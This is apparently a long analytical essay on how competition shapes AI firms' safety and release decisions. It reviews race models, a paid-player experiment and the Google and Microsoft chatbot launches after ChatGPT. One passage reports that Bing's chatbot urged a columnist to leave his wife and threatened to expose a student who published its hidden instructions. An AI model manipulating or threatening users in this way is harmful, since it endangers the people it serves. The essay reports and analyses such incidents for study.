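Early release is attractive in this model partly because a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. If it could not, the product would do the same harm again in the second period. A firm without a rival, whose tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, would then release at once only if the risk were no higher than about 12%, instead of 24%.

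The model also assumes that an unsafe product fails immediately. Suppose it has only a 20% chance of failing visibly in the first period. Even if the two firms' risks are perfectly correlated, a firm that sees no failure from its rival in that period would lower its estimate of its own risk only from 21% to about 18%. Firms would have less reason to wait for a rival's results. They would also learn less from their own releases, and might still be selling an unsafe product long after they could have withdrawn it.

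Real use may be the only good way to learn about some of AI's harms. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators can learn about harms only in this way, society should generally adopt AI faster, especially if it can reverse the decision. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of such harms. This argument does not extend easily to catastrophes, because regulators might learn about the harm only after the disaster had happened.

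Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a new technology gradually when it learns about the risks over time. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model cannot do this, because they must release to everyone or no one. Suppose the firm without a rival, facing a risk of 22%, could release to a tenth of its customers and learn as much as it would from a full release. It would expect to lose 0.01 in the first period and earn 0.78 in the second, for a total of 0.77, compared with 0.68 from releasing to everyone and 0.604 from testing first. A small release works less well if the danger is rare, or if a single malicious customer could cause a catastrophe.

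A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot withdraw it later. In the first race, going first was worth 0.14. If copies of an unsafe model kept doing the same harm and the developer had to pay for it, going first would cost it another 0.84 on average in the second period, so it would test before releasing. But if victims cannot trace the harm to the developer, or the developer has no money to pay them, the lasting damage falls on other people and the developer has no reason to wait.

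Open-weight models may still make other companies less rushed to release. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for these models because a cheap alternative makes it harder for a first mover to keep its customers, which reduces *k*. They also recommend making AI systems less similar, which can conflict with supporting open-weight models. If many companies adapt the same model, their systems may share its faults. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture were more likely to make identical mistakes.

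## Whether firms that are behind take more risk

The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model finish their systems at the same time, but in practice one AI company is usually ahead. "Ahead" and "behind" refer here to capability, not profits. A follower may skip tests because it expects to lose otherwise, while a leader can use part of its lead to test for longer. But a follower may be so far behind that skipping tests would not help.

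### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
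- *s* is the safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. If the team wins, its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower lets the leader win if

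*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

With the smaller lead, the follower could win only by reducing its own safety below 0.2. The leader prevents this by cutting its own safety just enough to stay ahead. As a result, leaders cause all the disasters in this model, even though followers are willing to take more risk.

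Weak teams also choose less safety when they know only their own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. Lowering safety hurts a team only if it would have won anyway, and a weak team rarely would.

The model leaves out the lawsuits and lost customers that follow a failure, so it probably overstates how much risk a leader would take. It also covers only one race, with a fixed lead. The ranking of AI companies changed several times in the second half of 2026, and a leader that expects to lose its position within weeks has little lead to give up for safety.

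### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can use a dangerous new technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind acts on its willingness to take risks only if the rivalry is intense and its technology is close enough to the leader's to have a reasonable chance of success. Otherwise, it does not use the technology unless it catches up.

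A simplified version of their calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a disaster costs the follower 1, losing to its rival costs *e*, and winning costs nothing. If the follower waits, it is sure to lose. If it acts now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. Its expected cost from acting is *d* + (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*, which is less than *e* if

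*e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*.

With a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the follower gambles if *e* is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5%, *e* must be above about 0.67, and at 1% it must be above about 0.91. A follower with almost no chance of winning does not gamble unless it regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster.

In the full model, Stafford and colleagues also let the follower learn. A follower that catches up can get the same performance more safely than before, so an intense race can be safer between equals than between a leader and a close follower. When the rivalry is mild or the follower's technology is poor, the risk rises if the follower catches up. The leader may also take more risk to win before a desperate follower causes a disaster. The leader has no such motive if a disaster harms only the player that caused it, but the follower still gambles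 under similar conditions.

For a company, *e* would be how much it loses when a rival wins. A start-up that sells only its AI system might have to close, whereas Microsoft would still sell office software. The model therefore suggests that the most dangerous follower is a company with a nearly competitive AI system and no other income. Such a company is more likely to be an entrant than an incumbent, although an incumbent whose main business depends on the outcome could have as much to lose. But losing is rarely as final for a company as it might be for a state, since a company with the second-best AI system can sell it at a lower price to customers who do not need the best.

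Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an *e* of 0.3, the follower stays out if the most powerful version it can build has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research reduces this chance to 16%, both sides use their most powerful versions at every stage, and the total risk rises. A large enough improvement in safety would reduce the total risk.

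### When the leader stops and waits

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down, as several AI executives proposed in 2026. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. AI is safe up to a certain level of capability, the safety threshold, which safety research raises at a constant rate slower than full speed. Whenever either firm's system is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

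In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches its level. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they advance at the speed of safety research. However, if the leader starts too far above the threshold, it keeps racing because a pause would take too long to be worthwhile.

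The danger depends only on the more capable system, so the follower's speed does not affect it at first. Only the leader can reduce the risk, and it must give up some of its lead to do so.

Whether the leader stops depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a firm developing at full speed increases its own profit by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%. Safety research advances at half that speed, and the risk is the same however far a firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research.

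When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, it is smaller than the extra growth, so both firms race and cannot sustain joint pacing. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader that slows to the speed of safety research loses 10 percentage points of its own growth but gains safety that is worth more, even if its rival never slows down. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

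In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small lead waits if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, but races if it expects the follower to keep racing. In the second case, racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's current profit and waiting is worth 0.3396, a difference of about 1.5%.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because racing then adds less growth. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%. Firms that value future profits more are also more willing to pace.

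These firms count only their own losses, so they accept risks that society would not. If the risk were 4% a year, both would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 33%. The model also assumes that both firms know the exact safety threshold. Real companies disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and a leader that sets the threshold too high could believe it was pacing while exposing everyone to a disaster.

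### What rivals can see

AI companies can use a new model internally before they release it, so a rival may not know it has fallen behind. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of their model in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that has promised to keep pace with safety research can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

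In the numerical example, with a disaster risk of 6% a year and an interest rate of 15%, the firms can sustain joint pacing if the delay is at most about two years. If the risk is 5.1%, the delay must be less than about two and a half months. Below 5%, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay is, and at 10% or more they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress before a release.

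Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. The next table gives the probability of disaster in their model, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

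Teams that know nothing about capabilities must all plan for an average race. Once they know, a leader with a close rival sees that it must cut safety to stay ahead. Information is more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms choose their speeds continuously. If one firm breaks its promise, the other can see this and respond, and the prospect of a response discourages racing.

Openness may therefore help most when the firms still have a long race ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes this argument about the race to AGI, though without modelling it. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to work on safety. But a follower that sees the leader about to finish may launch an unsafe system, because it has nothing to gain by waiting. The paper calls this a breakout and recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the winner's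 gains.

### Firms that think they are safer

A firm that thinks its rival is more dangerous has an extra reason to go first, which the same paper calls the "saviour premium". This can make a follower hurry too. The paper also argues that a worse catastrophe would not necessarily make either firm more careful.

Suppose the first firm to launch AGI gains a prize worth 10 if the system is safe, and pays 5 to launch it. Each firm believes any launch has a 90% chance of being safe, and that each firm would lose 100 if it were unsafe. A firm that launches expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 5 = −6. If it waits and its rival launches, it expects −0.1 × 100 = −10, so it launches. If the loss from an unsafe launch were 1,000 instead, launching would be worth −96 and waiting −100. The difference is still 4, because the firm faces the same chance of catastrophe either way.

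The size of the catastrophe does matter once the saviour premium is added. If the firm thinks its rival's system is only 85% likely to be safe, the advantage of launching first rises from 4 to 9 when a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and to 54 when the loss would be 1,000. So the firms most worried about a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. The paper cites Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a correction to what he considered the failings of OpenAI and Google. An entrant may therefore speed up the race even if it joined for the sake of safety.

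The premium can also be negative. If the firm thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's 90%, launching is worth −11.5 and waiting −10, so the firm waits. A follower that knew it had tested less than the leader would have a reason to wait. But each firm relies on its own judgement, and managers who believe in their company's safety work may find it hard to admit that a rival's is better.

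This argument assumes that the rival will certainly launch if the firm does not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because the follower still needs time to catch up, and the leader is more willing to pause when the risk of disaster is greater. The prediction that firms ignore a shared catastrophe is therefore more plausible when they are nearly tied. A leader that is two years ahead can delay for a year without letting anyone else launch first.

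### More firms in the race

A market with more AI companies has more companies behind the leader. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. In the paper's model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe if it does. With more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of the same total into speed and less into safety.

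Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it may raise or lower the risk. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, extra resources are more likely to lower the risk when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work as well as develop faster. The school also reports that if one firm could make a binding commitment to slow down and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, so in this model a more cautious company does not simply let others win.

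Mattias Polborn, one of the paper's authors, had earlier reached a different result about the number of firms in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The total risk depends only on the least restricted system. A firm with tighter restrictions than its rivals therefore weakens its product without making anyone safer, so it does better by loosening them to match the loosest.

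In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, provided that a firm would gain no more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose the gain is a tenth of the loss. With two equal firms, a firm that makes its product 1% stronger raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points, and the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7%. With five equal firms, the same improvement adds only 0.48 points, because each firm is less likely to win. Each firm would still lose just as much in a catastrophe, so the firms keep tighter restrictions and the risk falls to 4.5%.

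The result holds only if the extra firms are no keener to win than the existing ones, because the firm that values winning most determines how loose every firm's restrictions are. If a third identical firm joins the original two, the risk falls to about 6.1%. If the third firm values winning five times as much as the others, the risk rises to about 22%. A single follower that badly wants to win can therefore lead more cautious competitors to loosen their restrictions. Every firm dropping all its restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because no firm can make the world safer by restoring only its own.

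The two papers reach different conclusions partly because Polborn's firms do not have to pay for safety or divide a fixed supply of resources. AI companies compete for a limited number of specialist researchers and advanced chips, so in the short run a new company probably leaves less for the others. Armstrong and colleagues' results also suggest that more competitors usually increase the danger, though the teams in their model do not draw on a shared supply of resources. On balance, a race to AGI with fewer firms looks safer, but Polborn's model shows that the risk also depends on how badly each firm wants to win.

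### An experiment with paid players

The models above calculate what a rational player would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave in a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to act as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points than a safe one, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the points if they tied.

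Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 45% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict their behaviour. The results supported neither prediction. Players made unsafe choices about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

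They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just made a safe choice, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. However, in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was less than half as large (0.282) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

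The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After choosing unsafe development, however, players were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. A simpler analysis that assumed position had the same effect in all situations also found slightly more unsafe choices among players who were ahead.

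One difficulty is that players could get ahead only by making more unsafe choices than their rivals, so those who preferred unsafe development tended to lead. This could hide any tendency of players who were behind to take more risk. Controlling for first-round choices only partly corrects for this. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not plan these analyses in advance and that the results do not establish cause and effect. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support.

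The rules also gave players who were behind an unusually good reason to choose unsafe development. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who stayed behind collected 1.4 extra points for every unsafe choice at no risk. A real company can cause serious harm, and face lawsuits for it, without ever catching up with the leader. Players who were level could gain a lot from a small lead. Two players who chose safe development for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them had switched to unsafe development only in the last round, that player would have won 110.4 points. In the group with the highest risk, the player would have had a 10% chance of losing those points, so the average would still have been about 99.

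Companies differ from the participants in ways that could make them more or less careful. A participant could earn a bonus of up to £5, had two minutes for each decision and played against one stranger. A company has months to decide, employs specialists who may object, and has customers who remember its failures. But its managers may stand to gain far more than £5, and investors may press them to keep up with competitors.

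The experiment is better evidence about copying than about how much risk companies will take overall. Players copied a rival's unsafe choices even though they had no shareholders and no older business to protect. If companies do the same, a careful firm could become less careful after a competitor cuts corners on safety, whichever of them is ahead. But setbacks in the experiment harmed only the player who caused them, whereas an AI company would be risking other people's safety.

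## Google and Microsoft before and after ChatGPT

At the end of 2022 OpenAI, then a small company, released the kind of chatbot that Google had kept from the public for almost three years. Google was the incumbent in search, with at least 90% of the market. Microsoft also had a famous brand and enormous assets, but its search engine, Bing, had only about 3% of the market. Both companies should have been cautious if size and brand make a firm cautious, but only Google should have been if the cause is profits in the threatened market.

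### The chatbots Google held back

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) reported in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Meena scored 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86% for a person. They had not measured whether its statements were true. They wrote that Google would not yet offer a public demo because of difficulties with safety and bias. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the developers wanted at least a limited release, but Google's leaders refused.

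Google then enlarged the system and renamed it LaMDA. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who later left to found Character.AI, asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant and to offer a public demo. Google tried LaMDA in the Assistant internally but refused the demo. In May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing LaMDA at the next year's conference but dropped the idea after his claim that it was sentient caused controversy internally. In August 2022 Google let users try LaMDA in an app that confined them to structured scenarios (Gizmodo, *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*).

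According to Fox Business, current and former employees told reporters that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising. In the release condition, the fear for its reputation implies a large *R* (the future profit at risk), and the fear for its search advertising implies a small *G* (the gain from releasing now) because of the replacement effect.

The product's immaturity could explain the same conduct, because it would raise *p*, the probability of failure. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) found that known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies in which the model made claims about the world. In one example, the model's first draft of an answer said the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although her first solo exhibitions came after his main career. The model's safety scores were also far below those of the people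 hired for comparison. In April 2026 Pichai recalled that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic", according to PPC Land.

But OpenAI released ChatGPT with similar faults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". For immaturity to explain why Google waited and OpenAI did not, either LaMDA must have been much worse than ChatGPT or Google must have applied a stricter standard. Outsiders cannot check the first possibility, because Google never released the version that Pichai saw. Pichai gave the second explanation, saying that years of measuring the quality of search results had given Google "a higher bar".

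Cost may have mattered too. The basic version of LaMDA generated 16 candidate replies to every message and showed the user one. The finished version could also run several searches before answering. Running such a system at the scale of Google search would have been expensive, however accurate its answers were.

Bureaucracy probably added to the delay. A former employee said in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that before ChatGPT, Google's own engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's best models. But Google was not slow with every product. In the talk *Google Origins and AI Futures*, co-founder Brin (2025) said he had tried to sell Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, before it was cheap or polished enough. Google had no existing spectacles business to protect. One product from a decade earlier is weak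 evidence, but it fits the idea that Google was most careful where it already earned money.

The best evidence that Google had a real concern for safety dates from November 2022, about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company would not let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He thought it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way in this. His remarks cannot have been an excuse for losing to ChatGPT, because it had not yet launched.

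### December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and it had a million users within days. On December 5, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, spoke at a conference about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating but that the search giant*).

Google's leaders put the matter differently to their own staff at a company meeting that month, where employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to Newsio (2022), Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He and Pichai said that a mistake would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers. Dean also mentioned invented facts, bias and toxicity, so his concerns went beyond Google's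 image.

This is almost a description of *R*. Remarks to staff are often franker than remarks to the press, but these employees were worried that Google was falling behind, and caution was a more flattering explanation for this than slowness or underinvestment.

Google's conduct changed in the same month, when its management declared a "code red". The journalists Grant and Metz reported that Google had reassigned teams, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to help develop and release AI products. One executive called the effort make or break for the company's future. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and a former employee who had founded a competing start-up predicted that people would not click on advertisements if they got a perfect answer to every query. Altman also used the phrase "code red" in December 2025, when Google's Gemini was gaining on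 ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, according to an internal presentation described in the Deccan Herald. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of the technology. These risks are mostly legal, so they belong to *A*, the damages and fines Google might have to pay. For a planned demonstration of search with a chatbot, Google gave priority to accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products it set a lower standard, and would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google may have held search to a higher standard to protect its most valuable product, or because it knows people rely on search for facts.

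LaMDA could not have become much safer in a few weeks, so a fall in *p* does not explain the change. The obvious candidate is *G*, because Google might lose part of its existing business if it waited while a rival was in the market.

Google also learned from ChatGPT's release. Its popularity showed that people wanted a general chatbot, which would have raised *G* even for a firm that felt no threat. Many users also put up with its mistakes, which suggested that *R* was smaller than Google had feared. Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive the faults of a new product if the company called it an "experiment", according to employees quoted by Insurance Journal. Nobody outside Google can tell how much each of these changes contributed, because they all happened at once.

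### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. In a promotional video, a user asked Bard what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope. According to City AM's *Google*, Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first photograph of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken the first such photograph in 2004.

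Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on February 8 after its chatbot Bard made a harmless mistake about astronomy in an ad. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also mentioned a disappointing company event and investors' worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, so the loss is not a reliable measurement of *R*. The fall could therefore have taught Google's managers to test more carefully or to catch up faster.

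Google opened Bard to the public in March. The most detailed account of the decision is a Bloomberg article, republished by Insurance Journal, that draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. In tests shortly before the launch, one employee found that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

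Google had already discussed lowering its standards. It scores products on their readiness for release, and in December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers that 80% or 85% on "fairness" might be enough, instead of 99%, though child safety still required 100%. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

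Workers who talk to journalists are probably unhappier than most, and some at Google believed that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Gennai's statement confirms that senior leaders approved the launch after receiving a risk evaluation. Bureaucracy cannot explain the launch, because the review process had produced a case for waiting and the leaders went ahead. Google also had not solved the problem of invented facts, which Dean had given as a reason for caution. Fortune (2023) reported that, a month after the launch, Pichai called Bard's invented facts "expected" and said that nobody in the field had solved the problem.

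Google also tried to reduce *R* by separating Bard from its main product. Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, told staff in early March that "Bard is not search" (Mollman, 2023). In the earlier example, the incumbent accepted a risk of about 12% after an entrant's launch. If a new name and the word "experiment" halved its *R* from 300 to 150, it would accept a risk of 50/280, or about 18%. The product would be no safer, and some users would still rely on it. Krawczyk admitted that Google could not stop people from using Bard like search.

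### What Microsoft learned from Tay

Microsoft had already suffered the kind of embarrassment that Google feared. In March 2016 it released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within 24 hours users had got it to express support for Hitler. Microsoft withdrew Tay and apologised. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics. Tay also worried some of the Google employees who knew about Meena, according to Fox Business, so Microsoft's failure made people at Google more careful.

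Microsoft kept building chatbots. It told the Verge in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature codenamed "Sydney" in India in late 2020. In November 2022 a user there complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot had become rude. The New York Times later reported that some of the Indian tests had used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed them. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft not to rush the technology into Bing. In this case OpenAI, the smaller company, was more cautious than Microsoft, although it had released ChatGPT only a few months before.

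Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, as a preview for people on a waiting list. Within days users were publishing disturbing conversations. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It also threatened to expose the personal information of Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions. On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five questions in each conversation and 50 a day, then relaxed the limits slightly a few days later.

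Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model and that it had not fully anticipated people using the chatbot for entertainment. This oversight is surprising after Tay, which failed because people enjoyed provoking it. Microsoft had learned to restrict access at first and respond quickly, but not to test thoroughly how a chatbot behaves when users provoke it.

Microsoft also reacted differently to the two failures, withdrawing Tay, a research project with little revenue at stake, but keeping Bing running with new limits. A larger *G* would explain this. Better safeguards would also explain it, since limiting the length of conversations dealt with most of Bing's problem, whereas Tay had no such simple remedy.

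### "They have to defend it all"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was unusually open about the commercial motive. He told the Financial Times that the profit margin on search would "drop forever". He said that search profits were a bonus for Microsoft, while Google had to "defend it all". He told the Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning that Microsoft had forced Google to respond.

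The market shares show what Nadella meant. Google had 90% of the search market and Microsoft had 3%, so if AI answers added the same cost to every search, Google would pay about 30 times as much. Microsoft could also gain by winning customers, since one of its finance executives told investors that every percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft had little search business to lose by changing the market, so the replacement effect hardly reduced its *G*.

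Cost per query is therefore another reason, alongside the replacement effect, why the same product was worth less to Google. Microsoft could also use the technology in its office software, as O'Brien noted.

Microsoft's conduct supports Nadella's launch-day remarks, although such remarks are partly advertising and he had good reason to make the company look bold. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, put the technology into its search engine within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, and kept it there after the first scandal.

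Microsoft's behavior fits poorly with the theory that a valuable brand makes a firm careful. Microsoft had one of the best-known names in the world and could have paid almost any ordinary claim for damages, so both *R* and *A* should have restrained it. Perhaps its *R* was smaller than its brand suggests, since an office is unlikely to give up Word because Bing said something frightening. ChatGPT's reception may also have persuaded Microsoft that people would tolerate errors. In either case, Microsoft behaved like an entrant in search despite its size, which suggests that profits in the threatened market mattered more than size. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and Microsoft's managers may have been more willing to take risks than Google's.

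Microsoft gained little from its gamble on search. A year later, Bing still had less than 4% of searches worldwide, according to the web analytics company StatCounter.

### From Bard to AI Overviews

Google's next embarrassment came in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and Google suspended the feature. Sergey Brin said that the company had "definitely messed up" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*). He did not say why the tests fell short. Competition may have left too little time for testing, but people can also fail to think of the right test when they have enough time.

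In May 2024 Google put AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results in the United States. Early answers included advice to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on the discussion site Reddit, and to eat a small rock every day, an idea from a satirical website. Liz Reid, the head of Google search, wrote that the company had tested the feature extensively but that nothing was quite like having millions of people use it. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of jokes and satire as sources.

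Google could no longer protect its main brand by saying that the product was not search. Its willingness to take this step suggests that *G* had risen or that its estimate of *R* had fallen, and there is evidence for both. ChatGPT and other AI services were competing for people's questions. Google was also preparing to show advertisements within AI Overviews, which would offset some of the revenue lost to them. By November 2025 Pichai was telling users not to "blindly trust everything" that AI tools say (Tubefilter, 2025). Three years earlier he had told staff that Google had to be careful because people trusted its answers. If customers come to expect mistakes, each mistake damages the brand less.

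The cost explanation fits this step equally well. Pichai told investors in April 2024 that the cost of producing AI answers in search had fallen by 80% since Google began testing them a year earlier. Google also used part of the delay to learn about the product through that year of tests with volunteers, and the product improved. This is evidence against the idea that Google simply rushed.

Even so, an error in search reaches far more people than the same error in a start-up's chatbot. At the event where Brin spoke, the host said Google handled 10 million searches a minute. Suppose one search in ten produced an AI answer and one answer in a million contained dangerous advice. Google would then give dangerous advice once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. A start-up with a thousandth of the traffic and a fault rate 100 times higher would give dangerous advice 144 times a day.

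### Harm to the public or harm to Google

Before ChatGPT and in the first days after it, Google's leaders publicly explained their caution in terms of responsibility and risks to society. Inside the company, and later in public, they spoke about reputation. In 2025 Pichai said that Google had not got its chatbot to a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", according to NDTV. That standard depends on what people expect of Google as well as on what the chatbot might do to them. He also said that Google had faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, as reported in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Brin said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". By then Google regretted being late, so both men may have remembered their caution as more commercial, or more timid, than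 it was.

Concern for the public and concern for its reputation would usually lead Google to the same decision, because an answer that injures a user also damages Google's name. ChatGPT's release helps to distinguish the two motives. A competitor's launch did not make Google's own chatbot any less harmful, so if Google had been cautious only to protect the public, it should have kept waiting until the faults were fixed.

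On balance, Google's conduct fits a company that was mainly worried about harm to itself and changed course when waiting became the greater danger. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, Google could no longer protect them by holding back, and a safer chatbot from Google might have drawn some of them away from a more dangerous one. But this could explain Google's decision only if it believed Bard was safer, and its own reviewers had said that Bard was not ready. Employees also said that managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI products. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. It kept its strictest standard for child safety, which suggests that concern for the public still had some influence.

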